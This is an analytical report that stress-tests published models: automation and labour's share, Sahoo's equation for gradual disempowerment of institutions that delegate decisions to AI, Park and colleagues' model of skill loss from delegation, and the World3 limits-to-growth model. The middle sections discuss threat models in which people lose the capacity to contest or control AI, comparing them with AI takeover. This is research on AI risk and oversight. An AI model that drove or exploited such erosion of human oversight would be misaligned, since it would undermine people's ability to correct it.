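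Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the scenario closest to past experience, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise forever. In two others, automation is complete after 20 years or 5 years, and wages collapse shortly before. In the fourth, AI automates many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. A government that judged this fourth economy after ten years could reach the opposite conclusion from one that waited longer.

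The dates in these scenarios are assumptions. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The shape of the tail is harder to settle, because automation so far has reached only the easier tasks and provides little evidence about the hardest ones. Korinek and Suh argue that there is a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power. They add that a society could deliberately create a tail by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people.

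### Whether labour's share has to reach zero

Other economists have looked for conditions under which labour's share must vanish, without assuming any particular pace of automation. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, prove that it goes to zero if five conditions hold together:

- People can accumulate machines without limit, but each person has only one body in which to hold skills.
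- Machines are technically able to do every task in every sector.
- Firms that make robots find it profitable to use robots instead of people once capital is cheap enough.
- As people become very rich, they keep dividing their spending among goods in roughly the same proportions.
- Some households are patient enough to keep saving.

Ray and Mookherjee's proof needs no technical progress. Saving makes machines cheaper relative to people, so firms automate more. Aghion and colleagues' model takes the pace of automation as given, so automation can lag behind capital accumulation. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, accumulation drives automation, so the lag can't protect labour's share indefinitely. To choose between the two results, researchers would need to know whether automation is limited mainly by cost or by what machines can do.

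The theorem doesn't specify how long labour's share takes to approach zero. Ray and Mookherjee note that some sectors may remain unautomated at any date, however distant. The theorem also doesn't imply that workers become poor, since wages can grow without limit while capital income grows faster. Labour's share can stay positive if any one of the conditions fails, for example if people always add something to a task that robots can't supply on their own.

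The condition about spending fails if rich people increasingly want things that only other people can provide. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from the AI research organisation Forethought, gives a simple example in which a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)). K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction, and human services at most one.

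Prices follow the value of one more unit, so the share of spending that goes to human services can be calculated. With L fixed at 1, this share is 29% when K is 0.1, 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. It falls at first, then rises because once people have plenty of machine-made goods, another one is worth almost nothing to them. An observer who extended the early trend would therefore predict the wrong outcome. Going from K = 1 to K = 10 takes about 77 years if machine-made goods grow by 3% a year and about 8 years if they grow by 30%.

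Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero. Other things will also stay scarce, such as natural resources and patented products. Spending on armies, lawyers and advertising may stay high because their value depends on having more than a rival. Time is scarce too, and someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up some superior machine-made entertainment. The essay describes these arguments as varying in rigour, and none gives a date.

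A model's long-run outcome may be a poor guide to policy even when it is well established. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, study jobs that prepare young workers for better ones later. In their model, automating the junior work lowers long-run output if the automation saves little money, because fewer people pursue careers that depend on experience. Yet the transition is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Comparing only the two long-run states would leave out everyone who lives through the transition.

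### An endpoint built into the equation

In these economic models, changing the speed or the equations can change the end. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, reports the opposite: the date of disempowerment varies enormously, but the end does not. The paper describes institutions that respond to visible crises, hand decisions to AI and gradually lose the ability to challenge it. Its main equation is

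C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − α·U)

C is the institution's capacity to contest and change AI decisions, and D is the share of decisions it delegates. U is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. The erosion rates δ and α apply to delegation and disuse. Sahoo defines an irreversibility threshold as a level of C below which rebuilding is no longer feasible, and tests three settings:

| Scenario | δ | α | Years until the threshold |
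|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 |
| Aggressive | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 |

Sahoo concludes that the threshold is "not an artifact of specific parameters". Sahoo also concludes that ordinary safeguards, such as formal channels for contesting AI decisions, delay it by 5 to 10 years but do not change the endpoint. Sahoo therefore recommends far-reaching reforms, including protected budgets for prevention and decisions that require human deliberation.

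The three scenarios could not have produced a different endpoint. Every term in the equation for the change in C reduces C, so lost capacity never returns. If an institution always delegates a fixed share of its decisions, however small, C goes to zero for every positive δ. Even if total erosion were only 0.1% a year, capacity would fall below 10% of its initial level after about 2,300 years. Testing more values of δ and α, or sampling them globally, would only give more estimates of when capacity falls.

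The equation doesn't explain the threshold either. Recovery is impossible on both sides of it, so crossing it changes nothing in the model. Sahoo also says that institutions with high initial capacity can limit delegation, but under this equation they keep their capacity only if they stop delegating altogether and continue to use that capacity. The paper reports that the full set of reforms lets capacity recover, but this equation cannot produce a recovery at any parameter values.

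A fairer test would let capacity grow back. If hiring and training restore 5% of the missing capacity each year, even in an institution that delegates everything and leaves its remaining capacity unused, capacity settles at 0.05/(0.05 + δ + α). This is 50% in the conservative scenario, 23% in the baseline and 14% in the aggressive one. If the threshold were 20%, only the aggressive scenario would fall below it. The endpoint now depends on the parameters, most importantly the rate of rebuilding, which the original equation sets to zero.

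Sahoo leaves out rebuilding on the grounds that it would have to compete for money with crisis response and with AI that already works well, so institutions would not pay for it. As evidence, the paper reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover with the economy. These figures show that one government did not restore a budget over 17 years, but not that it was unable to, or how quickly expertise would return if it did. The paper lists its single case study and uncertain parameters as limitations, but not the lack of a term for rebuilding.

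### Does slow change leave time to respond?

People who notice that they are losing influence might stop the loss or reverse it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that this makes gradual disempowerment less urgent than an AI takeover or a coup. Those risks might become obvious only when it is too late to act, and powerful opponents would resist any response. Davidson thinks some of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people could study the problem as it develops and use advanced AI to help solve it. He also doubts that the few people who run leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had truthful AI advisers.

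In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that the ability to respond will erode in the meantime. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. States may use AI to shape what citizens believe, which could make it harder for people to coordinate. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, so that human expertise declines before AI is ready to replace it.

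In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit pointed to the British monarchy, where much is still done in the king's name although he has little say in it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded after a civil war and James II was overthrown. Davidson tried to construct the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, hundreds of decision-makers adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and rival countries can't verify each other's AI.

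The equation from the start of this section makes the two positions easier to compare. AI's share takes 4.39/s years to go from 10% to 90%, which is 88 years if s is 0.05 and 8.8 years if s is 0.5. If people can respond at full strength throughout, they have ten times as long to do so in the slow case. If their ability to respond instead shrinks in proportion to the share they still run, they can do only half as much over the same period, equivalent to 44 years at full strength in the slow case and 4.4 in the fast one. This erosion makes the problem harder, but people can still do ten times as much in the slow case as in the fast one.

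Slowness would be no help at all only if people also tried less hard when change is slower. This could happen if they react to how fast things are getting worse instead of how bad they have become. If effort is proportional to the speed of change, a transition ten times as slow provokes a tenth of the effort each year for ten times as long, so the total is the same. The disagreement between Davidson and Kulveit therefore depends partly on whether people respond to the level of a loss or to its speed, which researchers could study with historical cases.

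*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for containing only feedback that makes matters worse. Political movements, backlash and conflict could slow AI or reverse its adoption. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so major disruption could begin before advanced AI arrives. Expectations can counteract disruption or add to it. Fear of losing control could lead voters to demand restrictions early, while fear of losing a job to AI could lead students to abandon a profession that still needs them.

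A model that could inform this dispute would need an equation for the response, with at least one term that lets people regain influence. The equation would have to include the delay between noticing a problem and acting on it, since a law that takes ten years to pass would come too late for a transition that takes nine. It would also have to specify how the strength of the response depends on how much influence people have left, the speed of change and what people expect. Both the loss and the response would need rates in real units of time. The modeller could then switch the response off to see whether it affects the outcome, and vary its speed to find the slowest response that would still come in time.

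## A complete test of one published model of dependence on AI

In the model of skill and delegation by Park and colleagues, nobody notices a loss of skill and acts on it. The paper still describes its results as robust, and four of its claims are precise enough to check: that there is a lasting state with no skill and full delegation, that skill collapses suddenly once AI capability, K, passes a threshold, that this threshold is about 0.85, and that the loss is nearly irreversible. Results called "recalculated" below do not appear in the paper. They are this report's own calculations from the paper's printed equations, at its baseline values unless stated otherwise.

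### The parameter sweep

The table compares recalculated ranges with those from the paper's one-at-a-time sweep, which used different baseline values. Each recalculation starts from the same point as the paper's simulations, with a skill of 0.8 and 10% of tasks delegated, and searches for the value of K above which people eventually lose their skill.

| Parameter | Range tested | Threshold in the paper | Recalculated threshold |
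|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate, β | 0.01–0.10 | 0.825–0.915 | 0.70–0.76 |
| Learning rate, α | 0.02–0.10 | 0.865–0.915 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Social pressure, δ | 0–2 | 0.845–0.895 | 0.88 down to below 0.45 |
| Response to the skill gap, γ | 0.01–0.50 | 0.875–0.905 | 0.75, or none |
| Scope | 0.3–0.9 | 0.865–0.925 | Not in the equations |

At the baseline values, the recalculated threshold is just under 0.75, not 0.85. The rates of learning and forgetting change it only slightly, as the paper found. Social pressure has a much larger effect. At δ = 2, people with a skill of 0.8 end up handing everything to an AI with a skill of 0.45, because each person copies the others. At γ = 0.01, people hardly react to how good the AI is, so social pressure determines the outcome. Skill then collapses at every value of K, so there is no capability threshold.

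The missing parameter, scope, is the breadth of tasks that AI can take over. It is central to the paper's argument, which uses it to explain why calculators did no harm (a scope of 0.01) while AI in 2030 might (0.80). The paper sets scope to 0.7 in its simulations, but none of the printed equations include it, so readers cannot tell how it affects the result.

One natural reading is that scope limits the share of tasks people can delegate. With a scope of 0.7, they always do at least 30% themselves. If a rule also keeps AI switched off 20% of the time, they delegate 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of tasks and do the other 44% themselves. On this reading, the skill equation gives long-run skill levels of 0.26, 0.44 and 0.57 for rules of 20%, 30% and 40%. The paper's simulations gave fairly close values of 0.305, 0.418 and 0.528. The match is poor for a 10% rule, where the equation gives 0.09 and the simulations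 gave 0.218.

If this reading is right, the paper's recommendation of 20% practice works in its simulations only because the AI cannot do 30% of tasks. With 20% practice, people reach the critical practice share of 37.5% only if scope is below about 0.78. At the paper's scope figure for 2030, people would do 36% of tasks, just below the critical share.

### The starting point

The sweep did not vary people's starting skill or delegation. In the printed equations, delegation grows whenever K exceeds H − (δ/γ)D, where H is skill and D is the share of tasks delegated. When γ and δ are both 0.5, this threshold is H − D. People who start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate 10% of tasks therefore begin to delegate more if K is above 0.70. For people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2%, K must be above 0.93. From either starting point, some people who begin to delegate more later recover,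 because their skill is still growing and may catch up with the AI before they delegate too much.

The paper's supplement describes a graph for the second starting point in which skill stays near its maximum for every K below 1. Recalculation gives nearly the same result, except that skill collapses at a K of about 0.96. A collapse must occur somewhere below 1, because the amount of delegation that skilled people can safely start with shrinks towards zero as K approaches 1. At K = 0.99, the unstable point between the two outcomes is at 0.6% delegation, so starting with 2% is too much.

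Changing only the starting point therefore moves the threshold from 0.75 to 0.96, further than any range in the paper's table. This affects the paper's most practical conclusion, that AI crossed the threshold within a single generation of models. Park and colleagues base this conclusion on average benchmark scores, which they use as a measure of K: 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.94 to 0.96 for later models. For highly skilled people who rarely delegate, GPT-4 would have been well below the threshold and the later models close to it. Park and colleagues also caution that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in practice.

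When AI is better than a fully competent person (K above 1), the skilled outcome is no longer stable, and anyone who delegates at all ends up delegating everything, wherever they start. This result comes from the paper itself, and it is less sensitive to the paper's modelling choices than the figure of 0.85.

### Rebuilding the simulation

The agent-based version should behave much like the equations, since its 100 simulated people follow the same rules with some random noise. According to the paper, the threshold is 0.85 ± 0.03 in both versions. The recalculated value of 0.75 suggests that the program contains something the equations lack. Two candidates are scope and generational turnover, in which newcomers with average skill replace 2% of people at each step. The main text mentions this turnover, but the step-by-step description of the program omits it.

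Other details would stop someone from rebuilding the model from the paper alone. An AI failure sets everyone's delegation to zero "this step", but the description does not explain whether people then return to their earlier level of delegation or start again from zero. The main text reports a final skill of 0.16 when K is 0.9 and AI fails 5% of the time, while the supplement says skill settles near 0.35 in what seems to be the same case. The authors have published their code, which could resolve these questions.

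They did run some of the checks that agent-based models need. They doubled the length of their runs from 100 to 200 steps after finding that some simulations took more than 150 to settle. They also had newcomers enter with a fixed skill of 0.5 instead of the current average, and people still became dependent, but more slowly. All the runs they describe have 100 people, so the effect of population size is unknown.

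### Changing the equations

Park and colleagues also made one change to the structure of the model to test a common objection, that people who hand one task to AI can use the time to get better at another. They gave people two skills and a shared budget of time. When AI was good at only the first skill and people spent all the freed time on the second, their average skill ended slightly higher than without AI. When AI was good at both, both skills collapsed however people spent their time. This supports the main claim, though it assumes that people have no further skills to move to.

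A harder test adds random turnover, with tasks switching between people and AI at the same small rate in each direction. On recalculation, the low-skill outcome survives this easily, but the high-skill outcome is much more fragile. At K = 0.85 it disappears once the rate exceeds about 0.0018 per unit of time, and at K = 0.5 the limit is about 0.022. The high-skill outcome depends heavily on the fact that, in the original equations, people who delegate nothing never start delegating.

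The low-skill outcome also occurs in the rival model by Huang and Vishnoi, which has a different equation for forgetting. They describe their model as a tool for studying qualitative behaviour, not a calibrated account of how people act. They attribute the risk to the feedback between short-run gains and lost practice rather than to delegation itself. Both models contain that feedback, so their agreement supports the claim that it can produce a trap, but does not show that it is strong enough to do so in real workplaces.

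### What the data say about learning and forgetting

The critical practice share depends only on the ratio of forgetting to learning, so estimating it requires data on both. Park and colleagues calibrated their model with four studies, in education, medicine, navigation and aviation. They converted the loss reported for each study into a forgetting rate with the formula β = −ln(1 − loss)/time, so a loss of 21% over 12 weeks gives 0.020 per week. They set the learning rate to 1 by convention each time, so these studies provide no estimate of the ratio. Some of them do not measure forgetting either.

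The education figure, a 17% loss over four sessions, comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave nearly a thousand high school students (in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton) a standard GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or no AI. Students with the standard chatbot did better while practising, but once they lost access they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Because this is a gap between two groups, the students may have learned less during practice without forgetting anything they knew before. The version that gave hints largely removed the gap, which suggests that how people use AI matters as well as how much.

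The medical figure has better support as a measure of lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study by Budzyń and colleagues that the figure comes from.

According to the review, 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

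A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when their unaided work was measured after the AI period, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after people stop using AI. Their trial is too small to settle this, because the confidence interval for the experienced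 doctors still allows a relative drop of about 18%, close to the 21% in Poland.

The other two calibrations are weaker. For navigation, the paper uses a 30% loss over three years and cites *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), in which Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 drivers and retested 13 of them about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more on some measures, with a correlation of −0.68 on one part of a virtual maze task. This correlation doesn't measure how much skill the group lost, and the article reports no 30% decline. For aviation, the paper uses a 38% loss over 20 years and cites *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), in which Casner and Schooler put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. That design cannot measure how much skill pilots lose over 20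 years.

The paper's only estimate of both rates comes from fitting the model to school mathematics scores. This fit implies a critical practice share of about 24% instead of 37.5%, and uncertainty in the learning rate alone allows a range of 10% to 33%. The paper acknowledges that the fit cannot establish cause. The average score fell by about 2% between 2003 and 2018, from 500 to 489. The data therefore contain no collapse and cannot show where one would begin.

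### How long recovery takes

The supplement's recovery time of about 2,000 units, from zero skill to half of full competence without AI, can be checked against the skill equation. With D = 0, that equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), where ε is the small capacity to relearn from nothing. Its exact solution for the time from zero to a skill of H is

t = ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

With α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and H = 0.5, this gives ln(102)/0.0505, or about 92 time units. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which is the time to reach full competence if people kept learning at their initial rate, but in this model they learn faster as their skill grows.

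The paper's own sensitivity analysis supports the shorter time. It reports recovery times of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25, and the equation gives 77.7 and 27.9 if people start from a skill of 0.01 instead of zero. Even with ε = 0.0001, recovery from zero would take only about 184 units.

The claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo fails no matter how long a unit of time in the model is. The table shows how long people with a skill of 0.8 take to regain that level after they delegate everything for a while and then stop using AI.

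| Time spent delegating everything | Skill at the end | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 57 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 86 |

Recovery takes at most about three times as long as the period of delegation, so a decade of delegation would require up to about three decades of practice. That delay could still be a disaster if AI failed suddenly and people needed the skill at once.

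If ε is zero, people with no skill can never relearn, but this result holds only at exactly zero skill. Under the equations, people who start with any skill approach zero but never reach it, and they can relearn from any positive level.

If people can relearn this quickly, lasting dependence must come from the delegation equation. Nothing in that equation returns tasks to people once their skill is low. They keep delegating because the AI is better than they are, and social pressure adds to the effect. This is a strong assumption. Even if K falls to zero, so that the AI can do nothing, people with no skill who already delegate nearly everything will delegate more, because everyone else does.

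A modeller could add a term that returns delegated tasks to people at a constant rate, to represent regulation or employers who want a reserve of skilled staff. At K = 0.9, people with almost no skill would start to recover only if this rate exceeded about 0.29 per unit of time, nearly ten times the forgetting rate. Weak efforts to return tasks would therefore leave these people in the trap. Whether real institutions would make a stronger effort depends on politics and management, which the calibration studies do not address.

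### Which claims hold

| Claim | Result of the tests |
|---|---|
| A lasting state of no skill and full delegation exists | Holds for all positive parameter values, with small random switching and in a second model |
| Skill collapses suddenly above some level of AI capability | Holds for most settings, but not when people barely respond to the skill gap |
| The threshold is about 0.85 | Fails: 0.75 or 0.96, depending on the starting point |
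| Recovery takes far longer than the loss | Fails if people stop using AI |
| More practice preserves more skill | Holds, but whether 20% is enough depends on scope and on the ratio of forgetting to learning |

No data yet show whether the feedback between skill and delegation traps real people. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. One of the two tests they propose is to follow people over a long period and look for a sudden drop in skill as AI improves. Because the threshold depends on people's initial skill and delegation habits, researchers would need to compare people who start out similar in both.

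The other test is to take AI away and see whether people regain skill more slowly than they lost it. The recalculated times make this test more demanding, because the model predicts that recovery from a short period of delegation takes two or three times as long as the loss, rather than hundreds of times as long. The Norwegian trial had a suitable design, but its 13 doctors were too few to detect a difference of that size. A larger study could also let people choose whether to resume using AI afterwards, which would test the delegation equation directly.

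## The Limits to Growth model and fifty years of tests

World3 dates from 1972, so critics have had half a century to change its assumptions and compare its output with what happened next. It has about 150 equations, compared with two in the 2026 model by Park and colleagues. The Club of Rome, an informal group concerned with global problems, commissioned World3 from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens described the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012).

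### How World3 works

World3 treats the world as a single economy and follows population, industry, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Growth leads to more growth because industry invests part of its output in more factories, and children grow up to have children of their own. Other feedback loops slow growth as industry uses up resources, pollution shortens lives, and people want smaller families as they become richer.

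Some of these brakes work late. The modellers assumed that families may need a generation or two to adjust to higher incomes. Resources also stay easy to extract for a long time. Turner (2008) explains in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that industry in the model devotes 5% of its capital to extracting resources until nearly half the original stock is gone, but 60% once only a quarter remains.

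The "standard run" assumes no great change in people's values or in how the economy works. Population grows from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, when about 95% of resources remain. Later, extracting resources takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output collapses, along with the farming and health services that depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as people die from lack of food and medical care.

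When the modellers doubled the stock of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead of resource depletion. Pollution still caused the collapse when they also assumed that recycling cut the use of new resources per unit of output by three quarters. They concluded that different numbers could change the date of a collapse but would not generally change the pattern, which they called overshoot and collapse.

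A calculation much simpler than World3 shows why extra resources help so little. The modellers assumed a stock that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, the stock lasts 60 years. Doubling the stock extends this to 76 years, and also cutting use per unit of output to a quarter extends it to 110 years.

### Adding technical progress

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticised World2, the predecessor of World3, built by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester. He described his tests in an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974). World2 assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, while almost every study had found the opposite. Nordhaus built a simplified version in which population stayed constant or declined slightly, and people became richer than ever before. He also objected that output per unit of input never rises in World2 or World3,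 although it had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. Prices in the models also do not rise as resources run short, so nobody has a reason to economise.

Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one equation, which holds everything else constant, and compared it with historical data in which everything had changed. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the models, writes in *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018) that birth rates in a run of the full model followed the data qualitatively. This answers the charge about population but not the one about technology. The population charge is also weaker against World3, in which rising incomes reduce the desired number of children over most of the income range.

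A University of Sussex group centred its critique, *Models of Doom* (1973), on technology and added continuing technical progress to the model. *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025) recounts the group's argument that enough progress could overcome natural limits or keep postponing them. The original modellers had mostly tested one-time improvements, such as cutting resource use per unit of output to a quarter in 1975. After such an improvement, resource use starts growing again from a lower level. If efficiency instead keeps improving fast enough for total use to fall by 0.4% a year, a stock that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use never runs out.

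Nordhaus (1992) returned to the subject in *Lethal Model 2*, after the modellers published a sequel. In his own growth model, land is fixed, population grows by 1% a year and resource use falls by 0.5% a year. Without technical progress, income per person falls by about 0.3% a year. Technical progress of more than 0.25% a year is enough for income per person to keep growing instead, and the historical rate in rich countries was 1% to 2%.

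This result doesn't show what World3 would do. Even without technical progress, incomes in Nordhaus's model take about 220 years to halve, so the model produces a slow decline but no overshoot. It also assumes that firms can replace scarce resources with labour and capital fairly easily. Nordhaus acknowledged that prices can't prevent decline if a resource is essential and no technology reduces the need for it, and he concluded that only evidence about substitution and technical progress could settle the dispute.

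### Three changes of 10%

Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) looked for small changes to World3's parameters that would avert the collapse. According to *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019), they first changed each parameter by a small percentage to see which ones most affected the main variables. They then changed several of the most sensitive ones together, by 10% each. The table shows four of their combinations.

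| Parameter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed per unit of industrial output | +10% | +10% | −10% | −10% |
| Share of industrial output consumed | +10% | +10% | −10% | −10% |
| Lifetime of industrial capital | −10% | −10% | +10% | +10% |
| Years in which people can have children | – | −10% | – | +10% |
| Desired family size | – | +10% | – | −10% |

Vermeulen and de Jongh reported that changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975 averts the population collapse. Combination A is the more likely of the two combinations that change three parameters, because it slows industrial growth. Factories produce less and wear out sooner, and firms invest a smaller share of the output.

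Changes of 10% can alter growth greatly because growth is the difference between investment and wear. In an invented example, an economy needs three units of capital for each unit of yearly output. It consumes 40% of its output, spends 25% on farming and services, and invests the remaining 35%. If capital lasts 14 years, the capital stock grows by 0.35/3 − 1/14, or 4.5% a year. Combination A reduces this to 1.5%, and combination C raises it to 8%. At 1.5% growth, resources that would last 250 years at constant use last 104 years instead of 60. Since World3 stops in 2100, its output would not distinguish a collapse after that date from no collapse at all.

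A sensitive parameter can make a forecast less reliable, but it can also show where policy could have an effect. Heath and colleagues report that another pair of critics, Austin and Cottler (1977), argued that the output of such a sensitive model is of "little practical interest", but also discussed whether governments could change the sensitive parameters to avoid the problems. Combination A resembles a mild version of the modellers' own advice to hold investment down to the level needed to replace worn-out capital.

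Heath and colleagues then tested how often errors in the inputs would avert the collapse by chance. They ran World3 a million times with random parameter values. They based the spread of values on the modellers' published data where there were enough, and otherwise assigned a standard deviation of 5% to 20%, depending on how many sources supported the parameter. Population size varied widely, and by 2030 the middle 90% of runs covered a range of 3.76 billion people. Yet more than 95% of runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run. Of 100 runs they plotted individually, two showed population rising slowly until 2100 with no sudden fall.

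Both studies can be right, because a deliberate search easily finds a combination of parameter changes that random sampling rarely produces. If three parameters vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10%, the chance that all three are off by at least 10% in the required directions is about 0.4%. But this low figure depends on independence, and real economies with unproductive capital may also tend to have capital that wears out quickly.

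Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021) have since applied global sensitivity analysis to the whole model in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*. They state that early studies, Vermeulen and de Jongh's in particular, reached some incorrect conclusions because those studies assessed the inputs too generically. In their conference abstract, they do not specify which conclusions were wrong.

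### What the tests say about the modellers' reply

The modellers defended World3 by arguing that growth, limits and slow responses cause overshoot, whatever the exact numbers. A simple example supports them. If society takes 20 years to stop growth after a quantity passes its limit, a quantity growing by 4% a year reaches 2.2 times the limit, and one growing by 1% reaches 1.2 times. With an immediate response, neither exceeds the limit. Overshoot becomes collapse when exceeding the limit also lowers it, as when overworked farmland erodes.

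The modellers also said they had never forecast dates. *The Limits to Growth* states that the exact timing of events in the standard run "is not meaningful", and its graphs omit the vertical scales. But on the same page the modellers wrote that growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". In a summary of *Beyond the Limits*, their 1992 sequel, they expected collapse "within another few decades" if nothing significant changed.

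Heath and colleagues found a wide spread in the size of the population, but this affects only details that the modellers had already called uncertain. Vermeulen and de Jongh's result is more damaging because it concerns the pattern that was supposed to hold when the numbers changed. Continuing technical progress challenges the premise that limits stay fixed. None of these tests refutes the claim that growth overshoots if limits are fixed and responses are slow.

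Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no explicit sector for renewable resources, which makes a collapse nearly certain. All of their million runs omit this sector, though they add that including renewables might still not prevent a collapse. *Understanding World Models* contrasts World3 with a model built by a group in Bariloche, Argentina, around 1975, which found no comparable shortage of food or materials. The group asked a different question, how the world could best use its resources to meet everyone's needs, so its result shows that a better outcome is possible in a model but not that the world is heading for it.

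### Comparisons with data

Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original scenarios: the standard run, a world with many technical improvements, and a "stabilized world" that adds policies such as two-child families. The standard run fitted best overall. By 2000 it was within about 15% of the data for industrial output per person and about 5% for food per person. The stabilized world had about 25% fewer people than the real world.

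The close match on population is partly luck. Birth rates and death rates both fell below those in the standard run, and the two errors largely cancelled out. According to Heath and colleagues, by about 2017 the real population was 11% larger than in the standard run, and far more resources remained.

In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the researcher Gaya Herrington summarised her comparison of newer data with four scenarios from a later version of World3, including one with doubled resources. The data were closest to the doubled-resources scenario, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the comprehensive-technology scenario, which ends in a milder decline. Herrington found that the scenarios often still differed only slightly but would diverge much more after 2020.

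Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, instead adjusted the parameters until the model fitted the data better. The new version also overshoots and collapses, but most of its peaks are higher and a few years later. One of the parameters that changed most was the lifetime of industrial capital, which Vermeulen and de Jongh had also varied. Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University had earlier recalibrated the model and found that capital had become more productive and farming more innovative than the original allowed, though limits remained (Cambridge Network, *Innovations delay population collapse*).

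### Why a match before the peak says little

From the start, the modellers cited the model's good fit to past data. In a press report reprinted in Creative Computing as *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), Dennis Meadows defended the numbers by saying that the model matched trends from 1900 to 1970. But the team had calibrated the model with data from those years, as Turner notes, so the match was not an independent test.

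Turner's data were independent, but they end before the decline in the standard run begins. Scenarios with very different futures can look alike until then. In World3, extraction costs begin to rise when about half the resources are gone. Suppose use grows by 4% a year from 1970. Costs then begin to rise around 2015 if the stock would have lasted 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, 2030 if it would have lasted 500 years, and 2068 if it would have lasted 2,500 years. Data for 1970 to 2000 can't distinguish these cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Heath and colleagues make the same point with an exponential curve, which also fits past population and output but never declines.

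The comparisons can still rule out scenarios that had already diverged, such as the stabilized world. Recalibration doesn't solve the problem, because it fits the parameters to the years of growth, and what follows still depends on the equations. An article on the website Resilience quotes Nebel and colleagues as expecting resource depletion to cause a collapse "between 2024 and 2030", but it also quotes their caution about using the model beyond the peak.

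### How the pattern became a date

Critics and supporters have both treated World3 as a forecast. Turner found many publications, including a United Nations report, that wrongly described *The Limits to Growth* as predicting collapse by 2000, and some critics dismissed the model because no collapse had occurred. Among supporters, Hale's 2023 article *In 1972, MIT Scientists Predicted A "Global Collapse" This Century* adds in its headline that data "may prove them correct". Herrington complained in the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today* that headlines had oversimplified her research. Bardi (2025) says in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* that models are not predictions, but still reads the recalibrated curves as a cliff "right in front of us".

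A modeller can make this confusion less likely by separately reporting how often collapse occurs across the versions tested, how widely its date varies, and the smallest change that prevents it. In World3, collapse still occurs with most random errors in the parameters, its date is uncertain, and three well-chosen changes of 10% are enough to prevent it.

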